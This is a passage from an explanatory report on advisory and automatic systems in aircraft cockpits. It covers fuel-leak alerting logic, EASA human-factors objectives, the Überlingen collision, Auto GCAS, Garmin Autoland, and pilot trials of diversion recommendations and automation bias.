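The calculation is easy to get wrong in software. If the program checked the gap again a minute later, found it still large and multiplied by 20 a second time, the odds would jump to 40 to 1, or 98 per cent, even though the second check added almost no new information. The program has to assess the whole history of the gap at once. Otherwise it will count the same growth repeatedly and push the probability towards certainty.

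The pilot's original reason also matters. If the tank sensor had also failed a self-test, the odds of a leak under the earlier assumptions would be about 1 to 1,000, and the same growth would raise them to 1 to 50, or 2 per cent. That is still far above the normal rate of leaks, but a system that had recorded the failed test could reasonably wait for more evidence before interrupting.

### Thresholds and intervals

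How strong the new evidence must be depends on how much harm could result if the system wrongly stayed silent. The crew already knew of the first gap when they decided, so the threshold should apply only to what has changed since then. The system could warn them again once a leak is at least as likely as a sensor fault, which here takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. Requiring a ratio of only 3 would bring the warning earlier, when the probability of a leak is about 23 per cent, but would cause more unnecessary interruptions.

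Designers can test such a rule on recorded flights to convert it into kilograms, so that the crew can understand it. The limit should be set on how much the gap grows, not on a fixed waiting time. In the invented case, the aircraft loses 15 kg a minute, so the gap takes 20 minutes to grow by 300 kg. The Air Transat aircraft lost 6.65 tonnes in 55 minutes, or about 120 kg a minute, and at that rate the same growth would take two and a half minutes. The limit must also exceed ordinary measurement error, since fuel sloshing in turbulence can make tank readings fluctuate.

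A minimum interval between messages, such as ten minutes, keeps a reading that hovers around the threshold from triggering a stream of them. But if the last suitable airport will be out of reach in eight minutes, a ten-minute interval would delay the message until the crew could no longer act on it. The system should therefore calculate the latest time at which a decision is still useful and send the message before then, even if the interval hasn't ended. The interval after a fuel message should never delay a warning about a separate danger, such as a fire.

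Once the pilot has answered a low-fuel alert, the second message should show why that answer may no longer hold, rather than repeat the first alert more loudly. For example, it could read: "Fuel gap was 800 kg, now 1,100. A fixed sensor error would not grow. Run leak checklist?" This wording refers to the pilot's decision without calling it a mistake, and it remains true however common leaks are. It also proposes a check before a diversion, because a doubtful crew can more easily accept a checklist that may reveal which explanation is right than a demand to change their plan.

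If the pilot rejects this message too, what counts as new information changes. The crew has now considered a gap of 1,100 kg and its growth, so further growth at the same rate adds little. An imbalance between the tanks or an unusual oil temperature would be new. In the meantime, the system can keep the map showing which airports are within reach under each fuel figure, so the crew has a plan ready if it changes its mind.

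### Rejected advice and poor decisions

EASA asks for two abilities that can conflict. The corollary to HF-05 requires a system to process and act on the rejection of its proposal. HF-07 requires it to detect poor decision-making in a time-critical situation, and to alert and assist the user. A system that still rates its rejected proposal as correct will tend to classify the pilot's refusal as a poor decision. It could then satisfy HF-07 by repeating the proposal, which the corollary presumably rules out. The concept paper does not specify which objective takes priority.

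Under HF-05, EASA describes cognitive tunnelling, in which a person under stress fixes on one solution and has no capacity left to consider others. A pilot in this state may reject good advice because it does not fit the chosen solution. Under HF-07, however, EASA accepts that a decision can be judged only by the information the user had and the goals the user had to balance. It adds that a single decision need not be perfect if later ones can correct it.

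The signs that EASA suggests for HF-07 are too weak to meet the objective. They include the phase of flight, how fast the user operates the system and stress in the voice. These may show that a pilot is hurried, but a hurried pilot can still make the right decision. EASA also wants the system to find a suggestion that would achieve the goal "more effectively". Taken literally, that would justify an alert whenever the software found a slightly better plan, even during a landing.

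A better test is whether the pilot's plan breaks a safety limit under the pilot's own assumptions. On the 1,600-metre runway, the captain has rejected the wet-surface figure and declined a go-around. If the expected touchdown speed is 78 metres per second, the aircraft stops in 1,521 metres on a dry surface. The system should then stay silent, even if it still ranks a go-around higher, because the captain has already declined that advice. At 82 metres per second, the aircraft needs 1,681 metres and overruns by 81 metres even if the captain is right about the surface. The system should then alert the captain at once and give the speed as the reason.

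With this test, the two objectives rarely conflict. The pilot's rejection settles what the pilot has considered, and HF-07 covers consequences the pilot may not have seen. The objectives still conflict when the danger depends on the disputed fact and there is no time for new evidence to arrive, most clearly in collision avoidance.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. A controller had noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision avoidance equipment called for a climb, and the Boeing's called for a descent. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the crew followed the controller. The Boeing's crew followed their equipment, so both aircraft descended.

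The equipment had information that neither the controller nor the Tupolev's crew had. The units on the two aircraft exchange data by radio so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. When the Tupolev's crew descended, they also made the other aircraft's advice wrong, and they had no way of knowing it. Germany's BFU investigators faulted air traffic control for acting late and the crew for descending against the advisory. They also criticised contradictory international rules on which instruction came first. Crews must now follow the equipment even against a controller's instruction.

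The software's response to the override was also poor. In the 36 seconds between the first advisories and the collision, the Tupolev's equipment advised a climb and then a faster climb, while the Boeing's advised a descent and then a faster descent. Both units strengthened advice that only made sense if the Tupolev climbed, even though its measured altitude showed that it was descending. To replan around the override, the software would have had to treat the Tupolev's descent as given and tell the Boeing to climb.

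The software could reverse an advisory, but its conditions for doing so did not cover this encounter. Engineers changed them in the next version, 7.1, which detects when two aircraft are still converging vertically despite their advisories. A reversal takes time, and it can fail if the crew that disregarded its advisory changes course at the same moment. The case therefore supports both requiring crews to comply and improving how the software replans. Neither would have been enough alone, because a crew may not comply and a reversal may come too late.

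### Automatic recovery in the F-16

An unconscious pilot cannot act on an advisory. Since 2014, the US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with an automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, which takes over in that situation. The system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. When a collision is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot. In 2016, it recovered the aircraft of a student pilot who had passed out in a hard turn during training in Arizona.

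The pilot can override the recovery at any moment from the control stick. The designers ranked their aims: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then avoid collisions. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would almost certainly have pulled up already. A conscious pilot flying low on purpose rarely triggers it, so the system avoids most of the nuisance alerts that made Alaskan crews switch off their terrain warnings.

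An airliner could not wait as long. The height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive is roughly

h = V² (1 − cos γ) / (g (n − 1))

where V is the speed, γ the dive angle, g the acceleration of gravity and n the pull in units of g. At 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, a 5 g recovery takes about 140 metres. Large airliners need only be built for manoeuvres up to about 2.5 g, and at that limit the recovery takes about 360 metres. At a descent rate of 100 metres per second, the system would have to begin more than two seconds earlier, and earlier still for a gentler pull. The sooner it acts, the more often it will interrupt a pilot who has the aircraft under control.

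The override also creates a risk. Although an unconscious pilot does not use it, a disoriented pilot may cancel a needed recovery, convinced that the aircraft is climbing when it is diving. Auto GCAS allows the override despite this risk because a recovery that the pilot could not stop would be dangerous whenever the terrain map or a sensor was wrong.

### Garmin Autoland, December 2025

Garmin's Autoland is designed to select an airport, fly there and land when the pilot of a light aircraft can no longer fly. A person on board can start it, or it can engage by itself when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft, according to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) reports, citing Garmin, that the system was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air 200 with two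 pilots and no passengers landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

The pilots were not incapacitated. McMillin's *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* reports that the aircraft had a rapid, uncommanded loss of cabin pressure after leaving Aspen. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said in a statement quoted by SlashGear that the pilots were ready to resume manual control if the system malfunctioned.

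The official account is much less detailed. The FAA's statement, reproduced in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, confirms that the aircraft landed with two people on board, using an emergency autoland system, after the pilot lost communication with air traffic control. The agency is investigating, and its statement does not give a cause or say whether the pilots or the system started Autoland. The explanation of why the pilots left it on therefore comes from the operator, which has an interest in how the flight looks. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands after Garmin Autoland Activation*, adds that the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet. An aircraft can fly at that altitude without cabin pressure, so the second flight is consistent with the operator's account but does not confirm it.

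If the account is right, the pilots had an override and chose not to use it. Loss of pressure is a good reason for that choice, since a person short of oxygen can reason badly while feeling well. The event also shows that automatic action doesn't have to wait for proof of incapacity, as long as capable pilots can stop it. One successful landing is weak evidence of how reliable Autoland is, or of what it would have done if the pilots had intervened halfway down the approach.

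### When nobody answers

The argument for giving pilots final authority is that they can have information the equipment lacks. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, wants pilots to be able to override or disengage automated systems instantly and to retain ultimate authority over the aircraft. MCAS is strong evidence for this position. It received false data from a faulty sensor, and although the pilots could see that the aircraft was not stalling, they could not make a lasting correction without disconnecting the trim. Pilots can also use a braking report, a view of the ground or a conversation with a controller, all of which the software may lack. The law also holds pilots responsible for the result.

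The case for automatic action starts with pilots who can't make decisions. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports on a King Air C90A whose pilot died of cardiac arrest during the flight. A passenger landed it safely, but few passengers could. Regulators have accepted automatic landing for such emergencies, and *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA and EASA approved Autoland for another aircraft, the Pilatus PC-12 Pro, in September 2026. Insisting on the pilot's authority in such an emergency protects nobody, because the pilot can't exercise it.

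These positions differ less than they seem to. Auto GCAS and Autoland both act without permission and let a capable pilot take over. The remaining dispute is over how a system should interpret silence. A pilot who does not answer a fuel message may be unconscious or talking to a controller. A wrong guess does little harm if the system acts late and its action is easy to reverse, but much more if it acts early or is hard to correct.

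The hardest case is a pilot who responds but is impaired. A pilot short of oxygen might override a correct warning firmly and in a clear voice. But software that could set aside any override it classified as irrational could also set aside a correct one that it misinterpreted. One way to distinguish these cases is to look for evidence of impairment that is independent of the pilot's decision, such as a high cabin altitude with no sign that the pilots are wearing oxygen masks.

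An advisory system cannot take control in any of these situations, and it should not gradually acquire that power. Under the US rule on automatic flight controls, 14 CFR 25.672, "warning systems must not activate the control systems" for the systems it covers. An advisory system can look for someone else who can respond. On an airliner, it should first ask the pilot for an answer that takes one word or one touch, then alert the other pilot by name, and then alert the cabin crew. If the aircraft has a separate automatic system that regulators have approved for incapacity, that system should apply its own tests before it acts, rather than rely on the adviser's assessment that the pilot has made a poor decision.

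## Making a decision together

Most diversions have no single correct answer. An advisory AI can compare dozens of airports faster than a pilot can, but the pilot may know things that are not in any database.

Many airlines train crews to make decisions with a method called FOR-DEC. The letters stand for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check, and the dash marks a pause for thought before the decision. Advisory systems differ in how much of this process they take over.

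### Recommendation, continuous support and negotiation

An advisory system can gather the facts, compare the options and recommend one airport or a short ranked list. The pilot then has to reason backwards from the recommendation to check it. With continuous support, the system marks possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, such as a wet runway or a strong crosswind, but does not rank the airports. This lets the pilot form a plan before anything goes wrong. In negotiation, the pilot changes the weights or limits behind a recommendation, and the system recalculates.

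A single product can combine recommendations, hints and negotiation, but when the system is wrong, the pilot has to do something different with each. The pilot has to notice what a recommendation leaves out, judge which hints matter, and know which setting to change when negotiating.

### What a single score hides

Suppose an adviser rates airports A and B from 0 to 1 on fuel remaining at arrival, weather and facilities. It multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results:

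score = w₁ × fuel + w₂ × weather + w₃ × facilities

With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, airport A scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72.

| Airport | Fuel | Weather | Facilities | Score with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

A scores higher with the first set of weights and B with the second, so the case for A depends on how much weight the pilot gives fuel. The reversal doesn't establish which airport is better. If weather and facilities share the remaining weight equally, the airports tie when fuel has a weight of 4/7, or about 0.57. B leads whenever fuel's weight is below 0.5, and A leads whenever it is above 0.625, no matter how the pilot divides the rest.

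The pilot can now ask whether fuel matters more than weather and facilities together. It probably doesn't if the aircraft would reach either airport with a comfortable reserve, but it may if the crew suspects a leak. A display that showed only "A, 0.72" would hide both this trade-off and how close the result was.

A single score can also hide a disqualifying fault. For example, an airport C rated 1.0 for fuel, 0 for weather and 0.7 for facilities would score 0.74 with the first set of weights and rank first, although its weather is too bad for landing. The system should therefore remove airports that break a safety limit before it ranks the others.

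A single rating also hides uncertainty. B's weather rating of 0.8 could be the average of a 75 per cent chance of 0.95 and a 25 per cent chance of 0.35. With the second set of weights, B would score about 0.80 in the better case and 0.62 in the worse one, just below A's 0.63. A pilot who cannot change plans later may care more about the worse case than about the average.

Adjusting the weights does not help if the ratings are misleading. Suppose both airports leave more fuel than the flight needs, so the extra fuel at A has little value. If the designer had rated B's fuel at 0.85 instead of 0.6, B would lead by 0.85 to 0.72 even with the first set of weights. Adjusting the weights also cannot correct for a factor the designer left out.

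### A trial with 32 airline pilots

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared forms of diversion support in a simulated Airbus A320. The 32 pilots came from four German airlines, and all but two were first officers. Each pilot worked alone with one of four versions of a tablet application, and eight pilots used each version.

All four versions listed the surrounding airports with their runways, weather, flying time and fuel remaining at arrival. The versions differed in what they added to this list:

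- **Baseline:** nothing, and the pilot could open the list only in an emergency.
- **Recommendations:** up to three suggested airports in an emergency. Yellow and red marks showed where an airport barely met a criterion or failed it, and the pilot could edit the criteria.
- **Continuous support:** the same kind of marks during normal flight, adjusted to the type of emergency once one occurred, but no suggested airports.
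- **Both:** marks during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The "AI" was a weighted score the researchers tuned by hand. It resembled the score in the A and B example, but it penalised missing a criterion more than it rewarded exceeding one. The score did not use machine learning, so the trial tested ways of presenting advice, not the accuracy of a learned model.

Every pilot faced the same three emergencies in the same order. First, an engine failed after departure from Geneva for London. Next, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and the European mainland. Finally, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The researchers had prepared the scenarios with four other pilots. They designed the first one so that the system would give good advice and the pilots would gain some trust in it.

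After the engine failure, pilots decided faster with all three AI versions than with the baseline, by an average of 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 with continuous support and 119 with both. The 85-second difference narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent level of statistical significance (p = 0.066). In the medical emergency, pilots with both forms of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this result is also uncertain (p = 0.073). The airport closure put pilots under no time pressure, and decision times did not differ significantly between versions.

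Pilots who received only recommendations decided no faster than those with continuous support, because pilots who had not prepared had to check the recommendation first. In the medical emergency, five of the eight pilots with continuous support used a plan they had made earlier in the flight. Six of the eight pilots with both continuous support and recommendations used the recommendation to confirm a choice they already had in mind. Preparation helped less after the engine failure, because the pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft flew on.

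The researchers timed each decision from the moment the pilot opened the application or switched it to emergency mode, so the figures omit the effort pilots put into planning during normal flight. Doing that work earlier is reasonable if pilots have spare time in cruise, but the trial did not measure what they might have neglected while planning.

### When the recommendation is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume all is well when the automation gives no warning, instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. The Hamburg closure scenario tested for this bias. The system recommended Hanover, Hamburg's usual alternate, which has good ground connections for the passengers. But other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there, and the system did not account for traffic. In the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The table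 shows where the pilots went and how many of those who avoided Hanover gave traffic as a reason.

| Version | Hanover | Berlin | Elsewhere | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 7 | 0 | 5 of 7 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 4 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 of 5 |

The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only the table of airports, and had encouraged them to think beyond it and say whom they would contact. Any pilot who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of space, so those who chose Hanover had not asked. Pilots who asked about the airline's wishes heard that it preferred Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. This made Hanover more attractive, but every group got the same answer.

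If recommendations had no effect, a gap as large as six against one would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. If adding continuous support did not reduce the bias, a gap as large as six against three would arise by chance about 16 per cent of the time, by the same test. The trial therefore gives good reason to worry about recommendations on their own, but only weak evidence that combining them with continuous support is safer.

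Continuous support can bias pilots too. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's, although pilots considered the braking conditions acceptable. Baseline pilots mentioned the wet runways briefly or not at all. Pilots who saw the red marks found them hard to ignore, and one looked more closely at Hanover because of them, even while saying that Berlin's braking was fine. Marking harmless conditions in red is therefore bad advice, even if the system never names an airport, because a colour can steer a decision much as a recommendation does.

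### How poor advice survives checking

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) found in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* that pilots may accept a poor suggestion even after working out alternatives. They had 30 airline pilots use a computer to plan routes around storms. Ten pilots could only sketch routes, which the computer evaluated for time and fuel. Ten could also ask it for the shortest route within chosen limits on turbulence and precipitation. The last ten had both tools and automatically received a suggested route at the start of each case.

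On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. Four of the ten pilots who automatically received the suggestion chose this route, compared with three of those who could request a suggestion and one of those who only sketched routes. The groups were small, and a difference as large as four against one would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

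Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion worked out more than one kind of route in detail, so they did not accept it blindly. But several examined the alternative more strictly than the suggestion. They drew a western route, saw moderate turbulence near its end and rejected it, then returned to the computer's route without considering how the storms beside it might develop. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

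Making pilots do the planning themselves did not prevent mistakes either. One pilot who only sketched came up with the poor eastern route on his own. Another flew around the whole storm system and used 24 per cent more fuel than the sensible western route required.

In another case, the computer's advice was good. Four of the ten pilots who only sketched routes flew south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel than the northern route. All ten who received the automatic suggestion flew north. The advice prevented four poor choices here, whereas it was associated with three more in the other case.

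Whether such advice is worth having depends on how often it is poor and how much harm each mistake does. Let p be the share of flights on which the advice is poor, and suppose that choosing a route too close to storms costs k times as much as choosing one into headwinds. With the rates from these two cases, the advice does more harm than good when

0.3 × p × k > 0.4 × (1 − p)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the advice does more good than harm as long as it is poor on fewer than 57 per cent of flights. If taking the storm route is 100 times as bad as the other mistake, the limit drops to about 1.3 per cent. The rates come from groups of ten pilots, so these limits are only illustrations, but they show why an adviser that saves time on most flights can make flying more dangerous overall.

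### Rejecting good advice

A pilot can also reject advice that is correct. Zhang and colleagues tried to provoke disagreement in the medical emergency by having the system recommend Casablanca. The four pilots who helped prepare the scenarios had said they would rather fly to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife. But in the trial, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, and the other had no AI support. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. Pilots' stated preferences may therefore be a poor guide to what they do in an emergency.

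There is little evidence on pilots rejecting advice they should have accepted, because researchers have to know that the advice was right. In one NASA study, 12 airline pilots used a diversion planner to handle emergencies in a Boeing 737 simulator. In the most severe emergencies, four pilots rejected every recommendation when the display showed the planner's reasons, and three did so when it did not. These counts do not show whether the pilots were wrong to reject the advice.

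Testers need to include both good and bad advice in a trial, because the most distrustful pilots would look best if all the advice were bad, and pilots who accept everything would look best if it were all good. Testers should count how often pilots accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

### Letting the pilot decide first

One way to reduce automation bias is to show the recommendation only after the pilot has named an airport. Several pilots in the trial by Zhang and colleagues suggested this. One compared it with good crew practice, in which a captain asks for the first officer's view before giving their own, because a first officer who hears the captain's choice first may simply agree.

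Earlier experiments reviewed by Zhang and colleagues support this approach. People who had to make an initial decision before seeing the computer's answer relied less on the computer when it was wrong. But they disliked this step and had no help with it. Continuous support can provide that help without giving away an answer.

Suppose the pilot names option B and the adviser's score favours option A. The disagreement could prompt a useful check, such as whether it matters that A leaves more fuel. If both choose B, the pilot gains some confidence, although both may have overlooked the same problem.

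In a cabin fire, waiting for the pilot's own answer could waste time, so the adviser should show the nearest suitable airport at once, and the pilot can check it for immediate obstacles. Slower problems, such as the closure at Hamburg, leave time to ask the pilot first. This difference matters because the clearest case of automation bias in the trial occurred when pilots were not in a hurry.

### Changing the weights

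NASA has tested negotiation with its Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, which ranks diversion airports by factors such as fuel, distance, weather and medical services. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues had four airline dispatchers and two pilots use it at a simulated ground station. Each participant monitored up to 30 aircraft during two 50-minute sessions and handled about six diversions per session.

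In one session, the planner showed only its ranked airports, with weather and runway information for the selected one. In the other, it also showed the factors behind the ranking, an electronic checklist and a slider for adjusting each weight. For a medical emergency, the planner gave the most weight to arrival time and the distance from the airport to a hospital. In one example, it ranked Cheyenne above the nearer Denver because Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. A user who thought landing sooner mattered more could move the sliders and rerun the comparison.

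The participants preferred the version with the added features. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated their confidence in their chosen diversions at 7.83 with the features and 6.33 without them. They also rated the weights 8.33 for usefulness in making diversion decisions. But Brandt and colleagues report only ratings in this paper, so the higher confidence could reflect better decisions or just a more convincing display.

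In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, Strybel, Keeler and colleagues found that the same six people took an average of 101 seconds per flight-plan change with the added features and 64 seconds without them. With the features, participants spent more time looking at the planner and tended to spend less on other displays. They reported a lower workload despite the longer times. Strybel and colleagues leave open whether the extra time led to better decisions.

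Five of the six participants used the sliders to change the weight for distance when a fire broke out in a lavatory, but only one changed any weights in the medical emergency. When nearly everyone makes the same correction, the designer has probably chosen a poor starting weight. Correcting it before delivery would save crews from repeating the adjustment during a fire. If a change is one pilot's habit, an adviser could instead learn it from that pilot's past choices.

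In the later simulation with 12 airline pilots, five never moved a slider and two did so in only one scenario, perhaps partly because the pilots had received little training with the tools. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that pilots edited the criteria in only five of the 48 decisions made with recommendations. Negotiation may be valuable when a pilot disagrees with the system, but it is not reliable enough to be the main protection against bad advice.

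Negotiation can also create false agreement. Some pilots in Zhang's trial relaxed the criteria until their preferred airport appeared among the recommendations, then took this as confirmation. In the A and B example, a pilot who wants A can raise the weight on fuel until A wins, but the new score only reflects the pilot's preference. One pilot in the trial could not get his preferred airport recommended, which led him to think further about his choice. This was probably the most useful result of negotiation in the trial.

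An adviser can guard against false agreement by showing the original result beside the new one. For example, it could display the message "B leads with standard weights. A leads only if fuel counts for more than everything else combined." The pilot can still choose A, but can see the weighting that choice depends on.

### Arguments and alternatives

Users can express only priorities with sliders, but under the corollary to EASA's objective HF-06, the system should be able to act on the user's arguments. Under objective HF-08, it should propose alternative solutions and support its positions.

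Suppose the captain learns by radio that B's fire crew is off duty. This is a fact about B, so the system should lower B's facilities rating, say from 0.9 to 0.3. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, B's score falls from 0.75 to 0.57, below A's 0.63. Reducing the weight on facilities instead would make them count less at every airport. If the captain says the aircraft must not land without a fire crew, that is a limit, and the system should remove B from the list.

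Some arguments involve factors that the system does not model. If the captain says that Hanover will be full, an adviser without traffic data has no rating to change. It should tell the crew this and offer to exclude Hanover or mark it as unconfirmed until they have asked air traffic control. One pilot in the trial by Zhang and colleagues wanted an empty column for such cases. The column would also remind the crew that the list is incomplete.

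For HF-08, Layton and colleagues suggest having the computer find the best route of each kind, such as one north and one south of a storm, and letting the pilot compare them. In a diversion, the adviser could offer airport A, which leaves the most fuel, and airport B, which has better weather and facilities. To choose, the pilot would have to look at how they differ. But pilots might consider only the airports offered and miss a better one, so they need an easy way to add their own.

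### Do explanations help?

Pilots want reasons most when the advice surprises them. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed three test pilots and a former airline pilot. One said that if the system's advice differed from his own view, he would need to know why before he could accept or reject it. The four were even more concerned about systems that could not handle a complicated situation and added work by making unsuitable suggestions.

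An explanation can make a pilot trust advice more without making the advice better. In an early NASA test, 12 commercial pilots trusted an emergency landing planner most when it explained its logic. Trust is useful only if it rises for good recommendations and falls for bad ones. Zhang and colleagues' review describes mixed results from other fields, where explanations have often increased reliance on wrong advice, even among experts. Showing the system's confidence has worked better, but only if that confidence matches how often the system is right.

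The Hanover case shows how a truthful explanation can mislead. The system could correctly state that Hanover was close to Hamburg and had better weather than Berlin. Both reasons would strengthen the recommendation, but the explanation would omit traffic, because an explanation built from a calculation can include only the factors used in it.

The pilots in that trial seemed to recognise this problem. Three of the 32 wondered why the system had recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted the criteria. But 17 wanted to know exactly what its figures included, such as whether the flying time covered the approach or the fuel figure included the final reserve. They had less need to know how the software worked than whether its information answered their own question.

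The most useful explanation may therefore be a short statement of what the advice covers and leaves out. A general warning before the flight was not enough in the trial. A specific message at the right moment, such as "Hamburg closed. Other diverted traffic not included," might work better. The designers would have to anticipate that an airport closure makes traffic important, even if the system has no traffic data. No trial described here has tested such a message.

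Explanations also take time to read. For A and B, the adviser could show one line, "A: 700 kg more fuel. B: better weather, full fire cover," and give the weights and sources only if the pilot asks. It should also use physical units. NASA's developers replaced abstract scores with quantities such as nautical miles, which a pilot can compare with other information in the cockpit.

### Acceptance and who keeps the decision

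In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 30 of 32 pilots saw the quick overview of information as the system's main benefit. Even the baseline version provided this overview, by collecting data that crews now gather from several places. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the coloured marks, although seven insisted that the marks had to make sense.

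Some pilots who disliked recommendations felt that the system took the decision away from them. Others did not feel this way, because questioning the system was part of their job. The Hanover result gives some support to the first group, since six of the eight pilots who received recommendations followed the poor advice even though all eight had full authority to go elsewhere. A pilot with final authority can reject a recommendation but may not see a reason to.

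These results have limits beyond the size of the groups. Each pilot worked alone, whereas an airline crew has two people who can question each other. A first officer might have mentioned the traffic at Hanover, or both pilots might have accepted the same recommendation. The pilots also lacked some of their usual tools and could not talk freely with dispatchers and controllers as they would during a real diversion.

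### Claims for the newest assistants

Newer cockpit assistants combine these forms of support, but developers have published more about what the assistants are meant to do than about how they affect decisions. For example, the maker's description of FOR-DEC AI would also fit the system that recommended Hanover, which helped pilots compare options and left the decision to them. The description is therefore not evidence of whether FOR-DEC AI causes automation bias.

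Pilots using the HAIKU project's rerouting mock-up set priorities, which is a form of negotiation. The session with six pilots tested whether they understood those priorities, but it did not test whether they chose better routes.

DLR's 2025 simulator study of AIR-DA dealt with situational awareness and workload. Both matter in a diversion, but pilots can feel well informed and unhurried while following poor advice. DLR's task display deals more with dividing work than with choosing an airport. To compare either system with the 2024 trial, researchers would need to give pilots some wrong recommendations and count how many pilots accept them.

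Language models could make negotiation easier because pilots could state an argument in ordinary words instead of finding the right slider. But a diversion often develops over several exchanges, and in such conversations language models have tended to keep relying on early assumptions.

As with the fuel calculation, ordinary software should therefore do the arithmetic, and the language model should only interpret what the pilot says. If the captain says, "We have plenty of fuel, I want better facilities," the model could propose changing the weights from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The software would then calculate 0.62 for A and 0.76 for B. The display would show the old and new weights for the captain to confirm, along with an explanation taken directly from the calculation.

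## Fitting the assistant to the individual pilot

Pilots differ in how much explanation they want, which jobs they like to hand over and how they weigh fuel against facilities. An adviser that stores these preferences could spare a pilot from making the same correction on every flight. But some settings also affect the other pilot or the aircraft's safety margin, so they cannot vary from pilot to pilot.

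### Which preferences can vary

The table divides each kind of preference between the pilot, the airline and the limits that nobody may change in flight.

| Preference | The pilot can choose | The airline decides | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Detail of explanations; speech or text for routine messages | Standard wording and the least a message must contain | Colours and sounds of warnings |
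| Task sharing | Whether the system looks up weather unprompted | Which pilot does what, and which checks need two people | What regulators have approved the system to do |
| Trade-offs between options | How much extra fuel or better facilities count among safe options | Cost priorities and the list of approved airports | Runway length, minimum fuel and crosswind limits |
| Alert thresholds | An extra, earlier notice of a shrinking margin | The range for that notice | The point at which a warning must sound |

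Presentation is the safest aspect to personalise because it changes how the pilot receives the facts without changing the facts themselves. Timing needs more care than wording. A pilot may want no routine messages during the approach, but a warning about a fuel shortage that develops then can't wait. The preference should therefore apply only to messages that would be just as useful later.

Preferences about trade-offs should apply only after the system has removed the airports that break a safety limit.

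Alert thresholds are the hardest to personalise because pilots also draw conclusions when they hear no alert. Suppose one captain sets the runway overrun alert to a margin of 400 metres and another sets it to 200. A first officer lands once with each captain and hears no alert either time. The lack of an alert means that at least 400 metres remain on the first landing, but only that at least 200 remain on the second. The alert should therefore have the same threshold on every flight. A personal setting can add an earlier notice, which the display labels as that pilot's own.

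### How much to explain

EASA calls the amount of detail in an explanation its "level of abstraction". Under objective EXP-13 of the concept paper, the designer defines this level according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system. EXP-14 adds that users should be able to customise the level, if the system offers customisation at all. EASA describes these ways of setting it:

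- The designer sets a default during development.
- The user presets a level.
- The system adapts the level to the context, within limits that the designer has fixed.

An adviser can combine default explanations, pilot presets and automatic adjustments. In a diversion, the default explanation could be one line for each airport. A first officer who is new to the system could preset a longer version that includes the weights and sources. During a cabin fire, the system could shorten both pilots' explanations to one line, because EASA expects users to need concise explanations when time is short. Under EXP-16, the user can still ask for more detail.

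A pilot's trust in the assistant would be a poor basis for automatically adjusting the detail of its explanations. EASA observes that users who trust a system may accept less detail, and that those who don't may ask for more. That may be what users want, but a trusting pilot is the most likely to accept a wrong recommendation unchecked, and a shorter explanation would remove the detail that might prompt a check. Statements of what the advice leaves out, such as the other diverted traffic in the Hanover scenario, should therefore appear at every level of detail.

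Expertise is also ambiguous. A captain with 15,000 flying hours may not need to be told why a crosswind matters but may know little about how a new adviser calculates its scores.

### Adaptable and adaptive systems

The level of explanation is adaptable if the user sets it in advance and adaptive if the system changes it with the situation. The same distinction applies to task sharing. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a hybrid system, either side can start a change.

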